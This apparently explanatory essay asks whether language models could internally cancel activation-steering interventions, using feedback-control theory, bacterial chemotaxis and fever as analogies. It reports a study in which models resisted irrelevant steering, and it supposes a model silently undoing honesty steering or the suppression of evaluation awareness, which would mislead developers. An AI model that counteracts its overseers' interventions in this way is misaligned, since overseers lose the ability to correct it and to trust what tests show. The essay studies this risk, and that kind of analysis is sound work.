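# Will models with internal feedback cancel safety interventions on their activations?

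## Language models, activation steering and feedback control

Large language models are neural networks that write text one piece at a time. For each piece they compute long lists of numbers, called activations. Since about 2023, researchers have been changing what models do by editing these numbers while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. It is now a common tool in AI safety research, used to make models more truthful or to study how they behave when they do not recognise a test. Steering works only if the rest of the network does not undo the edit. A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, holds a quantity near a target by counteracting whatever pushes it away, whether the push is helpful or harmful. A controller inside a model would therefore counteract any edit that pushed its quantity away from the target.

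Activation steering has been tested as a way to make models more honest. Under pressure, models sometimes assert what they treat as false elsewhere. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) built a direction for honesty from paired honest and dishonest examples and added it to the activations of seven open models. They scored the results on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question, used to find out what it treats as true, with its answer when pressed to say otherwise. Steering raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's smaller models, from 20.8 to 38.0.

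Now suppose an operator does the same to a model that contains a corrective mechanism. A later part of the network detects that some internal quantity has left its usual value and gradually adds the opposite until the honesty score is back near 20.8. The operator's logs would show no fault, because the code is still adding the vector at every step. So far this is a thought experiment. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which raised the question, lists steering towards honesty-relevant concepts among the cases that remain open.

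### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, here simply an ordered list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then goes up through a stack of layers (Llama-3.3-70B has 80). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector at each token is the residual stream, an idea that Bau Lab credits to Anthropic's paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of a 2026 review of that paper, one block of the network does this:

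x₁ = x₀ + Σ h(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

Each h is an attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the extended text.

Information therefore travels up the layers within a single pass and forward along the tokens, but never back down the layers within a pass. So anything that corrects an edit has to sit in a later layer or at a later token. Later layers could make such a correction, because layers communicate through the residual stream. *Talking Heads* found, in two language models, that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them.

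### How steering edits the stream

The standard edit is one line of arithmetic. If h is the residual stream at some layer and token, v the steering vector and α a strength that the operator chooses, the model carries on with

h′ = h + αv

For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), the vector v = (1, 0) represents honesty, and α = 3. The edited stream is h + αv = (5, 1), so every later layer receives 5 as the first number instead of 2.

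An operator can also remove the stream's component along a direction v. If v has length one, the edit is h′ = h − (h·v)v, which turns (2, 1) into (0, 1) when v = (1, 0). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this kind of ablation gives no control over the degree of the intervention, and that the resulting vector isn't guaranteed to be in a meaningful part of activation space. One model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense when the direction was ablated.

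In the same toy stream, a model would cancel the steering if a later layer added (−3, 0). The stream would return to (2, 1), and all layers above that one would compute exactly what they would have computed without steering. To cancel ablation, the layer would add (2, 0) instead. The architecture allows this because each layer adds its output to the stream, so a later layer can reverse an earlier change. Experiments are needed to determine whether any trained network does this.

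The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to take the model's average activation on examples that show a behaviour and subtract its average on examples that do not. Góral and colleagues took the difference within each pair of examples and kept the main axis along which those differences varied. McKenzie and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to decompose activations into a large set of directions, or latents, many of which people can name (one of theirs is "culinary terms"). To steer, they added a multiple of one latent's direction to the stream at every generated token. To ablate a latent, they measured how strongly it was active and subtracted that amount of its direction.

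The effect of steering depends on the strength of the edit and the layers where it is applied. McKenzie and colleagues report that low strengths have hardly any effect and high ones produce repetitive or incoherent text, so the useful range lies in between. When Góral and colleagues steered at a single layer, the honesty scores of two Qwen models fell from 27.0 to 24.4 and from 23.4 to 20.9. Spreading the edit smoothly across the network's depth raised the same models' scores to 33.9 and 30.1. With Mistral-7B, the single-layer edit did better (40.7 against 32.9). A steering vector can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, because it was applied in the wrong place, so a disappointing score is not evidence that anything in the model resisted it.

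### Why safety researchers steer

Steering is appealing largely because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes little compute to apply (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). It also relies on the finding that truthfulness, refusal and sentiment all seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. Li, Patel and colleagues used this early on in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They looked for directions associated with factually correct statements and shifted the activations along them while the model answered.

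More recently, steering has been used in testing. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its developers learn little about how it will behave in use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers addressed this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. They steered the model along SAE latents and contrastive directions connected with evaluation, and it then remarked less often that it was being tested. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic later looked for unspoken awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview and studied what happens when that awareness is suppressed from outside. Cancellation would be particularly harmful here, because if the network restored the representation unnoticed, the developers would wrongly believe they had seen how the model behaves when it is unaware of being tested.

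Steering has side effects even when a model does not resist it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two of Google's Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and no activation method achieved a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt without also causing worse side effects. On the larger model, one of the strongest methods raised expression of the target concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. Steering still lets researchers adjust the strength of the intervention, which a prompt does not, and it can produce stronger effects than prompting does. Researchers therefore use it despite its known side effects, but if models began to compensate, they would have to steer more strongly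 and accept more of those side effects.

### What a feedback controller does

The thermostat is the usual example of feedback control, and Åström and Murray (2006) use it in their textbook on feedback systems. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, the reference, and a sensor measures the room at 18. The error is the reference minus the measured value, here 2 degrees, and the thermostat responds to it by turning on the heating. A draught from an open window is a disturbance because it changes the temperature without changing the reference. As the room cools, the error grows and the heating runs for longer. The loop is closed because the heating changes the temperature that the sensor measures next.

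The thermostat can do this without any information about windows. Åström and Murray simulate a car under cruise control whose mass varies from 1000 to 3000 kilograms. In each case the car settles at the desired speed within about five seconds, even though the controller never measures the mass and responds only to the error in speed. This property makes the idea worrying for steering, because a mechanism of this kind could oppose a steering vector without prior exposure to one, as long as the vector disturbed something the mechanism already regulates.

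A control system counteracts a disturbance regardless of its purpose. If a visitor brings a fan heater into the room for a sick guest, the thermostat turns the radiators down, just as it would if the visitor meant to make everyone uncomfortable. Mansell and Carey (2015) argue in *A perceptual control revolution?* that a sugary meal is a disturbance to blood sugar, which the body controls, and that it is a mistake to think of the meal as a stimulus that causes a response. By analogy, a steering vector is a disturbance to a variable that the model controls.

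Two other arrangements can produce the same steady room, and in experiments on models they are easy to confuse with feedback.

One is feedforward compensation. For example, a sensor on the outside wall can turn up the heating as soon as the weather gets colder, before the room cools. The correction depends on a prediction, so, as Åström and Murray note, feedforward needs a good model of the process, or its corrections will be the wrong size or come at the wrong time. The outside sensor also can't correct for someone opening a window. The counterpart in a transformer would be a layer that reads the injected vector and writes a fixed opposite, with no later check on whether the two cancelled.

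The other is insensitivity. A house with very thick walls hardly changes temperature when the wind picks up, even if it has no thermostat. Similarly, a vector added to a transformer's activations will have little effect if it points in a direction that later layers barely read. A large model may also have more activity in the residual stream competing with a given push. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ali and colleagues that larger models seem to "drown out" one common kind of steering, which is equally consistent with feedback and with insensitivity.

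One can test whether a system controls a quantity by disturbing that quantity and checking whether the system's output opposes the disturbance. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* illustrates the idea with a parable of William James's. Iron filings move towards a magnet and Romeo moves towards Juliet, and the two look alike until something gets in the way. A card in front of the magnet stops the filings, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet, changing his path to reach the same end. Marken's equations describe this more exactly for a well-functioning controller. When the reference is zero, the controller's output is approximately −d/F, where d is the disturbance and F is the effect of a unit of output on the regulated quantity. The quantity stays near its reference, so the disturbance hardly shows in it but shows clearly, with its sign reversed, in the controller's output.

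This gives a usable test for language models. In what Mansell and Carey call the test of the controlled variable, an experimenter disturbs a quantity in various ways and watches for actions that oppose the disturbance. If a steered model behaves as if it had not been steered, the experimenter should look inside it for an opposing signal that grows with α and changes direction when v does. Insensitivity predicts no such signal. Feedforward predicts one, but the signal should fail to cancel the steering correctly when the experimenter interferes between the point where the model reads the vector and the point where the vector takes effect.

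The analogy calls for some caution because people have stretched it before. Marken, Mansell and Carey write in the tradition of perceptual control theory, which treats the behaviour of living things as the control of perceptions. The Alignment Forum's *Perceptual Control Theory* entry says that it is unclear whether the theory is valid and that it hardly narrows down what a mind could be like. One can describe almost anything that settles into a state as "seeking" that state. The engineering concepts are sound whether or not the psychological theory is, but they are informative about a language model only once somebody has identified the parts of the control loop in it.

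### The question and its three conditions

McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of responses, the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. They call this endogenous steering resistance. They say it could protect a model against an attacker who tampers with its activations, but could also undermine safety techniques that rely on the same kind of access, such as Inference-Time Intervention, because the model "has no way to distinguish beneficial from adversarial perturbations." AE Studio, where several of them work, points out, for example, that a model resisting all steering would also resist being steered away from harmful content.

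The remark is an argument rather than a result, since every vector in the main experiments was irrelevant to the task and none was beneficial. The step from "cannot tell the two apart" to "resists both" is also rather quick. A controller opposes pushes that take its regulated quantity away from the reference, whatever their purpose, and leaves alone pushes that do not affect that quantity. Nor does it oppose pushes towards the reference. A thermostat, for example, does not counteract a fan heater in a room that is still too cold. Which vectors a model resists therefore depends on what it regulates, if it regulates anything. If it regulates something like relevance to the question, then a vector for cookery disturbs that quantity, and a vector for honesty may not.

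In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask what a person, group or system needs to control something. Their answer includes the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, and enough capacity to deal with disturbances. They are mainly thinking of people and institutions, but the requirements apply with little change to a mechanism inside a network. A model would have to meet three conditions to cancel a safety intervention on its activations the way a controller would.

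1. The model has a reference. Something in the network or in its context fixes a value for the quantity that the operator wants to change, and the steering does not shift that value as well. If the vector moves the target along with the quantity, no error arises and there is nothing to correct.

2. The model measures the deviation. Some later computation has to receive a signal that depends on the gap between the reference and the steered value, and the signal has to be roughly right. Steering can corrupt the measurement too. A thermostat whose sensor sits next to the fan heater misreads the room.

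3. The model has the means and the memory to correct. It must be able to write in the direction opposite to v, strongly enough to match α. And since operators usually apply the same vector at every token, the correction has to last. A correction that depends only on the present error shrinks as it succeeds, and so leaves part of the push in place. To remove a constant push entirely, a loop of the simple kind has to store up past error, which engineers call integral action, and a language model would need somewhere to keep that store from one token to the next.

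## How a feedback loop cancels a constant push

How much of a constant push, such as a fixed steering vector, survives a feedback loop depends on how the loop computes its correction. One equation is enough to show this:

y = u + d

Here y is the regulated quantity, d is the push and u is the controller's correction. Let the reference r be 0 and the push be 1, so y stays at 1 without correction. In a steered model, by analogy, y would be how far the activations moved along the steering vector, d would be the steering strength α, and u would be whatever later computation adds along the same direction. The arithmetic below is exact for the equation but not for a steered model.

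### Proportional action leaves a remainder

The simplest controller makes its correction proportional to the present error:

u = K(r − y)

The number K is the gain. With r = 0 the rule becomes u = −Ky, and putting that into the first equation gives y = −Ky + d, or

y = d/(1 + K)

At K = 4, the quantity y settles at 0.2 and the correction at −0.8, so the loop removes four fifths of the push. The loop can never remove the whole push, because the correction would be 0 if y were 0.

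A higher gain leaves less of the push (0.1 at K = 9, 0.01 at K = 99), but delay limits how high the gain can be. Suppose the controller acts on the value of y from one step earlier. Then y(t+1) = 1 − Ky(t), and at K = 4, y goes 1, −3, 13, −51 and so on, swinging further from zero at each step. With this delay, y settles only if K is below 1, which leaves more than half of the push in place. Correcting more slowly avoids the problem. If u moves only a tenth of the way towards its new value at each step, y settles even at K = 4, going 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and eventually down to 0.2.

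*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2nd ed., 2020) shows the same trade-off in a process that responds with a lag. Its example changes the reference instead of adding a push, but the formula for the remaining error is the same. With gains of 1, 2 and 5, the error settles at 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 of the change, with more oscillation each time, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. Operators of early controllers removed the remaining error by adding a fixed term and adjusting it by hand, which works as long as conditions stay the same. Integral action adjusts this term automatically.

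### Integral action removes the push

An integral controller changes its correction for as long as there is an error, and keeps the correction it has built up:

u(t+1) = u(t) + k(r − y(t))

Take k = 0.5 and start with u = 0. The push arrives at step 0, and somebody removes it at step 21.

| Step | Push d | Correction u | Quantity y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
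| 3 | 1 | −0.875 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 1 | −1.000 | 0.000 |
| 21 | 0 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| 22 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 23 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

While the push is on, the error halves at every step and the correction approaches −1, the opposite of the push. The controller never measures d, but the correction still approaches −1 because that is the only value at which it stops changing.

The same argument proves the general case. If the system comes to rest, then u(t+1) = u(t), so k(r − y) = 0 and y = r. Åström and Murray give the continuous-time version and mention that engineers sometimes call the property "the magic of integral action". The proof holds even if the process is nonlinear and its parameters are unknown, but it assumes that the system settles, which a badly chosen k can prevent. In the toy system, the error is multiplied by 1 − k at every step, so it shrinks smoothly for k between 0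 and 1, shrinks while flipping sign for k between 1 and 2, and grows for k above 2.

Integral action is standard in industry, usually combined with proportional action. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers combined the two. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues built such a controller outside the model to steer its activations.

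The push has an effect before the loop cancels it. The sum of y over all the steps is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, or d/k in general, so a slower loop allows a larger total effect. With k = 0.01, 37% of the push remains after 100 steps. If each step is a token, the steering would have on average about 63% of its full effect over a 100-token answer. An evaluator who looked only at short answers might therefore see little sign of a loop that would cancel the vector completely over a long answer.

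### What happens when the push stops

At step 21 in the table, the push is gone but the stored correction is still −1, so y jumps to −1. This after-effect is as large as the correction stored by the time the push stops, and it points in the opposite direction from the push. If the push had stopped at step 3, when the stored correction was −0.875, y would have jumped to −0.875.

A proportional controller without a store has no after-effect in this system, because when the push ends, y falls from 0.2 to 0 and the correction disappears with it. The sluggish version of the controller does have one, because its correction takes time to fade. A system that was insensitive to the push from the start has no after-effect either. An after-effect is therefore evidence that something built up a correction and kept it, and an experimenter can look for one without knowing where in the system the store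 is.

Neuroscientists look for after-effects for this reason. In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, two monkeys used a brain–computer interface, which turns recorded neural activity into movement, and the experimenters added a rotation to that mapping. The monkeys' aim was off by about 20 degrees at first, and the error fell gradually as they adapted. When the experimenters removed the rotation, the monkeys missed in the opposite direction, by about 12 degrees for one and 17 for the other. If the toy arithmetic carries over, each monkey had stored a correction for more than half of the rotation.

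### Whether the push was a good one

Nothing in the derivation depends on the sign of d. Write the error as e = r − y. The integral rule gives y(t+1) = y(t) + ke(t), and so

e(t+1) = (1 − k)e(t)

The push determines the first error and does not appear in the calculation after that. A push of −1 produces the same table with every sign reversed.

The controller's equations also don't include whether a push is helpful or harmful. Suppose the best value of y, by some standard outside the system, is 1, in the way that a higher honesty score is better than a lower one. The reference r is still 0. A push of +1 moves y to its best value and a harmful push of −1 moves it to 2 away from that value, but the loop returns y to 0 in both cases. To treat the two pushes differently, the controller would need the best value somewhere in its equations, and the obvious way to put it there is to set r to 1.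 Changing r, or the measurement of y, differs from pushing because the loop then moves y towards the new value.

An ideal controller therefore cannot distinguish good pushes from bad ones; McKenzie and colleagues made the same argument about models. But it does not oppose pushes towards the reference. For example, suppose the toy system has a built-in deficit of −1, so that y = u − 1 + d. With d = 0, the integral loop raises its correction to +1 and y climbs from −1 to 0. If an operator supplies d = 1 from the start, y is at 0 immediately, the error is 0, and the loop does nothing. If the operator supplies it only after the correction has reached +1, y briefly rises to 1 and the loop withdraws its correction until y is back at 0.

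In each case the quantity ends at 0, where it would have ended without help. The push saves time and does work that the loop would have done. A push of 1.5 would achieve no more, since the loop would remove the extra 0.5. So the loop would not keep opposing a vector that helps the model do what the loop already regulates for, but the vector would also add nothing beyond r. This limits its use for safety, because people mostly steer models to get behaviour that the models don't settle into by themselves.

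### Where cancellation stops

A feedback loop cancels a push completely only if its correction can grow as large as the push, its stored record of past errors does not fade, and the push stays constant. Real systems often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Suppose first that the correction u cannot exceed 0.6 in size. The integral loop starts as before, with y at 1 and then 0.5, but at the next step u reaches its limit of −0.6 and stays there (saturation), leaving y at 0.4. With a larger push, d = 2, y settles at 1.4. Once the loop is saturated, any further increase in the push passes through in full, so an operator could overpower the loop by steering harder.

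Saturation can also make an after-effect last longer than the size of the applied correction would suggest. As Åström and Murray explain, saturation breaks the feedback loop, because the actuator (the part that carries out the correction, such as a throttle) stays at its limit whatever the measurements show. The error remains, so the store keeps filling. In the toy system it grows by 0.2 at every step and reaches −2.75 by step 12, although the applied correction is limited to −0.6. If the push stops then, y drops to −0.6 and stays there for eight steps, until the store has run down enough for the correction to shrink. Engineers call this windup. Åström and Murray simulate it with a car on cruise control that meets a 6-degree hill. The throttle saturates soon after the hill begins at 5 seconds. The car is back at its set speed at 25 seconds, but the accumulated correction holds the throttle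 at its limit, so the car overshoots and settles only at about 40 seconds. Designers can prevent windup by adding a path that keeps the store near the limit.

A leaky store is the second way for cancellation to fall short. Let the store lose a tenth of its content at every step:

u(t+1) = 0.9u(t) + 0.5(r − y(t))

The loop settles when what it adds equals what it loses, so 0.5y = −0.1u and u = −5y. Then y = −5y + 1, which gives y = 1/6, or about 0.17. With leak λ and learning rate k, the remainder is λ/(λ + k) of the push. A proportional controller with a gain of k/λ, here 5, leaves the same amount, so proportional and integral action differ by degree. A store that leaks quickly behaves like proportional action, while one that leaks very slowly is hard to tell from a perfect integrator, with a remainder of only 2% at a leak of 0.01.

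Living cells have this problem because growth dilutes the molecules that hold a correction. Qian and Del Vecchio, in *Realizing 'integral control' in living cells*, prove that in synthetic genetic circuits the remaining error becomes negligible if all the controller's reactions are much faster than the dilution, which matches the ratio in the formula. For a language model, the corresponding comparison would be between how fast a correction builds up over tokens and how fast the model loses it.

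People's corrections to their movements are incomplete in much the same way. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, a review, describes a widely used model of how people adapt when an experimenter distorts what they see of their own movements. The model is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Ke(t), where A is the share of adaptation retained from one trial to the next and K is the learning rate. This is the leaky integrator with different letters. It predicts that adaptation levels off where learning balances forgetting, and that increasing learning without changing forgetting should make adaptation more complete. Van der Kooij, Brenner and colleagues (2015), in *Visuomotor Adaptation*, tested the second prediction by magnifying the errors that people saw, and adaptation did become more complete. In the toy system, doubling the error signal would lower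 the remainder from 0.17 to 0.09. The experiment supports forgetting as the cause of incomplete adaptation, though the review argues for a different account of what the error is.

In one design in *Anti-windup strategies for biomolecular control systems*, the controller is a pure integrator within a set range and becomes leaky outside it. Outside that range, it no longer cancels the push completely, but the leak helps keep the system stable.

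The third case is a push that keeps growing. Let d rise by 0.1 at every step, starting from 0, and go back to the perfect integrator with k = 0.5. Then

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.1

and y climbs through 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 towards 0.2, where it stays. The correction grows as fast as the push but always lags behind it. The remainder is the slope divided by k, so a push that grows twice as fast leaves twice as much. If the correction also has a cap of 0.6, the loop reaches it after about eight steps, and from then on y grows as fast as the push does.

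A push that changes sign at every step has an even larger effect. When d alternates between 1 and −1, the integrator is always correcting for the previous step, so y ends up swinging between 1.33 and −1.33. Integral action cancels constant pushes completely but can amplify others.

### The internal model principle

One can build a controller that cancels the alternating push. Change the rule to

u(t+1) = −u(t) + 0.5y(t)

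and y runs 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on to 0. But a constant push of 1 now leaves y at 1.33. Each rule works perfectly against the signal that it would generate if left alone. With y at 0, the integral rule reads u(t+1) = u(t), which produces a constant, and the new one reads u(t+1) = −u(t), which produces an alternation.

This observation is a case of the internal model principle, which goes back to Wonham and Francis (1976), *The internal model principle of control theory*. That paper dealt with linear systems. A later note with the same title, Wonham (2018), states the principle in two parts for a much wider class of systems. First, a controller that works by error feedback and regulates perfectly contains an internal model of the outside signal. Second, if the regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters change, the system must have both error feedback and an internal model. An internal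 model here is a part of the controller that can produce the same kind of signal as the outside world does. For a constant push, a single stored number is enough.

The assertions hold only if the system is stable, meaning that from any starting point it converges to a trajectory determined by the outside signal. The system also has to use error feedback, which means that the outside world can drive the controller only when there is an error, and at zero error the controller runs by itself. Finally, the outside signal has to be detectable from the controller's state. In the toy system it is, because u settles at −d and d can be computed from u. For the second assertion, these conditions have to hold over a rich range of parameter values.

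That last condition distinguishes feedback from a lucky match. Suppose a feedforward mechanism cancels the push by writing −1. If every correction then becomes a tenth weaker, so that y = 0.9u + d, the feedforward mechanism still writes −1 and leaves 0.1 of the push. The integrator moves its correction to about −1.11, which brings y back to 0.

Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulation without calibration* that an integrator needs no calibration, because the same rule produces every constant. An internal model of a more complicated signal has to match that signal's parameters exactly, which they call unrealistic in practice. In *Event Disturbance Rejection*, Cecconi, Bin and colleagues (2025) simulated a model neuron disturbed by a train of spikes, and gave the controller a copy of the circuit that generated the spikes. An exact copy removed the disturbance from the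 output, while a copy with slightly wrong parameters left some of it, though too little to make the neuron fire. A simple loop could therefore cancel a fixed vector more easily than any other push an operator could choose.

The principle applies only to perfect regulation in the long run. A proportional loop with K = 4 has no internal model and still removes 80% of the push, which could be enough to defeat a safety intervention. So even if researchers found no integrator in a language model, the model might still cancel much of a steering vector. But if a model cancelled fixed vectors completely, and kept doing so after researchers changed the strength of its corrections, they would have good reason to look for an error signal and a stored quantity that settles at the opposite of the vector.

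### Integral feedback in a bacterium

Biologists have found a loop of this kind in *Escherichia coli* and identified its parts. The bacterium swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. When it senses more of an attractant, such as a nutrient, it tumbles less often and so keeps going the same way. But if the concentration stays at its new level, the tumbling returns to its old frequency, whatever that level is. Biologists call this perfect adaptation.

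Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism. The regulated quantity is the activity of the receptor complexes, which makes the cell tumble. Attractant lowers this activity. Methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors, raise it, so methylation plays the part of the stored correction. One enzyme adds the tags at a constant rate, and another removes them only from active receptors. In its simplest version the model reads

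rate of change of methylation = V₁ − V₂A/(K + A)

where A is the activity, V₁ and V₂ are the top speeds of the two enzymes, and K is a constant of the second one. Take V₁ = 1, V₂ = 3 and K = 2. At A = 1 the two terms are equal and methylation holds steady. If attractant knocks A down to 0.5, removal slows to 0.6 while addition continues at 1, so tags accumulate and raise the activity until A is 1 again. The concentration of attractant is nowhere in the equation, just as d is nowhere in the rule for the integral controller.

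Barkai and Leibler's model shares two features with the toy system. First, the correction does not rely on finely tuned numbers. When they changed all the parameters at random by a factor of two, more than 80% of the resulting systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Second, the correction has an after-effect. Adding attractant lowers the activity for a while, and removing the attractant raises the activity above normal until the surplus tags are gone.

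*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) then made the connection to engineering by showing that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model. The paper also argued, along the lines of the internal model principle, that any robust form of perfect adaptation needs some kind of integral control. The bacterium's loop is a useful precedent because nobody designed it, and no part of it looks like a controller until one writes down the equation.

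Later experiments show that adaptation depends heavily on the store, and that the store falls short of the ideal. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes bacteria without the enzyme that adds the tags. After evolving in the laboratory, one strain responded to attractant over about the same range of concentrations as normal cells, but its response had not faded after several minutes. In the toy system, this corresponds to y going to 1 and staying there. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports that adaptation in normal cells became less precise as the stimulus grew, for every attractant tested. Saturation would produce that pattern, since a receptor has only so many places for tags, but other departures from the ideal model could too.

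Incomplete cancellation also makes the system useful to the cell. In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note that the feedback guarantees a return to the resting state when the input remains constant. A bacterium swimming towards food meets a rising concentration, which is the growing push of the earlier example. The lag in its correction should keep its tumbling below normal for as long as the concentration keeps rising.

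The resting activity itself, which equals KV₁/(V₂ − V₁) in the equation, depends on how much of each enzyme the cell contains. Barkai and Leibler point out that a cell could shift its resting activity over long periods by making more or less of these enzymes, while still adapting to attractants in the short term. In the example above, raising V₁ from 1 to 1.5 moves the resting activity from 1 to 2, and the loop then returns activity to 2 after a disturbance.

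## Changing the target versus pushing against it

Attractant and extra enzyme have different lasting effects on the bacterium because they enter its loop at different points. To compare such entry points, the toy system needs one more equation, for the sensor:

m = y + b

Here m is the sensor's reading and b is a bias, an amount by which the reading is always off. The controller has no access to y itself, so the integral rule becomes

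u(t+1) = u(t) + k(r − m(t))

As before, y = u + d and k = 0.5, and all variables start at 0. At step 0, someone makes one change of size 1 and leaves it in place. In the last row of the table, they also disable the loop by holding u at 0.

| Change | y at step 0 | y at step 1 | y at step 3 | Final y | Final u | Final reading m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance, d = +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
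| Reference shift, r = +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sensor bias, b = −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Disturbance, d = +1, loop disabled | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

In a heated room, the disturbance is a fan heater, the reference shift is a turn of the dial, the sensor bias is an ice pack on the thermostat, and the last row is a fan heater with the thermostat unplugged. With the thermostat working, the fan heater has its full effect at once, but the effect then fades. Turning the dial does nothing at first, because the radiators have not yet warmed the room, but its effect grows and then lasts.

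### Why a biased sensor works like a new target

The controller uses the reference and the reading only through their difference:

r − m = r − (y + b) = (r − b) − y

The loop therefore regulates y towards r − b. A reference of 1 with an accurate sensor gives the same errors and corrections at every step as a reference of 0 with a sensor that reads 1 too low. Nothing in the loop could reveal which had happened, and an outside observer who saw only y and u could not tell either. The observer would have to compare the sensor's reading with that of an independent thermometer. The two readings agree after a reference shift and differ by 1 after a sensor bias.

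A control system controls its perceptual signal, and it controls the outside variable only as far as the signal tracks it. Marken treats this point as central to the study of living things. One of his examples is a pilot who controls the pitch and roll that the cockpit displays. If the display were off by five degrees, the pilot would fly the plane five degrees off level and see nothing wrong.

A sensor bias can also hide a disturbance. Suppose a push of +1 comes with a sensor bias of −1. The reading is then 1 − 1 = 0, which equals the reference, so the loop makes no correction and y stays at 1.

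### Fever and overheating

Body temperature shows the difference between changing a target and pushing against it. In fever, as *Temperature as a Neglected Variable in Cancer* explains, the body generates and defends a higher core temperature, while a body heated from outside works to get rid of the heat. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, gives the textbook contrast between a patient with a rising fever and a marathon runner at the same temperature. The patient lies under a blanket and shivers, despite already being warmer than usual. The runner's target has not changed, so the runner sweats heavily, but the body's cooling mechanisms can't keep up with the heat.

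The toy system predicts how external cooling should affect fever and overheating. In fever, r = 1 and y has settled at 1. A cooling push of −0.5 lowers y to 0.5, but the loop then raises its correction from 1 to 1.5 and brings y back to 1, so the cooling ends up changing only the size of the correction. In overheating, r stays at 0 and a push of +1 is applied, but the correction is limited to 0.6 in size, so y settles at 0.4. A cooling push of −0.4 then brings y to 0, and the loop does not oppose it because it moves y towards the reference.

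Lenhardt, Negishi and colleagues (1999) tested the fever case in *The effects of physical treatment on induced fever in humans*. They gave nine people a fever on three separate days by injecting interleukin-2, an immune signal. From the third to the eighth hour after the injection, each person had one of three treatments, in random order: a cotton blanket, a stream of air at 15 °C, or warm air that they could adjust to their own comfort.

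| | Blanket | Cold air | Adjustable warm air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak core temperature (°C) | 38.4 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| Core temperature summed over time (°C × hours) | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Oxygen consumption | normal | 35–40% higher | normal |
| Shivering | rare | common | rare |

Core temperature did not differ significantly, but the increase in oxygen consumption was clearly significant. Blood pressure and stress hormones also rose during cooling, and the subjects were miserable. Lenhardt and colleagues concluded that doctors should avoid active cooling in unsedated patients with moderate fever. In the toy system's terms, y hardly moved and u grew. With only nine subjects, whose temperatures varied by about half a degree, the experiment cannot show that the body cancelled the cooling completely. A real effect of 0.3 degrees would also fit the data, and a proportional or leaky loop would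 leave some of the cooling uncancelled in this way.

When something weakens the loop, cooling works much better. Poblete, Romand and colleagues (1997), in *Metabolic effects of i.v. propacetamol, metamizol or external cooling*, treated 20 sedated, ventilated patients with fever. External cooling lowered their temperature from 39.1 to 37.1 °C, while propacetamol, a fever-reducing drug, did not change it. In *Effect of cooling on oxygen consumption in febrile critically ill patients* (1995), cooling took 12 ventilated patients from 39.4 to 37.0 °C. These patients were much sicker than Lenhardt's volunteers and the cooling methods differed, so the contrast between 0.3 and 2 degrees is only a rough guide to how much the defence matters. Evidence from healthy people also suggests that it matters. *Experimental hypothermia by cold air* used drugs to suppress shivering in volunteers and concluded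 that cold air lowers core temperature enough only if something inhibits the body's own regulation.

For overheating, doctors recommend the opposite of Lenhardt's advice. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *HeatStroke Infographic* recommends active cooling for heat stroke, preferably immersion in ice or cold water. The recommendation is strong, although the society rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. A thermometer reading of 39 °C therefore isn't enough to decide whether cooling will help, because the doctor also has to know what temperature the body is defending.

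### Does fever move the target or bias the sensor?

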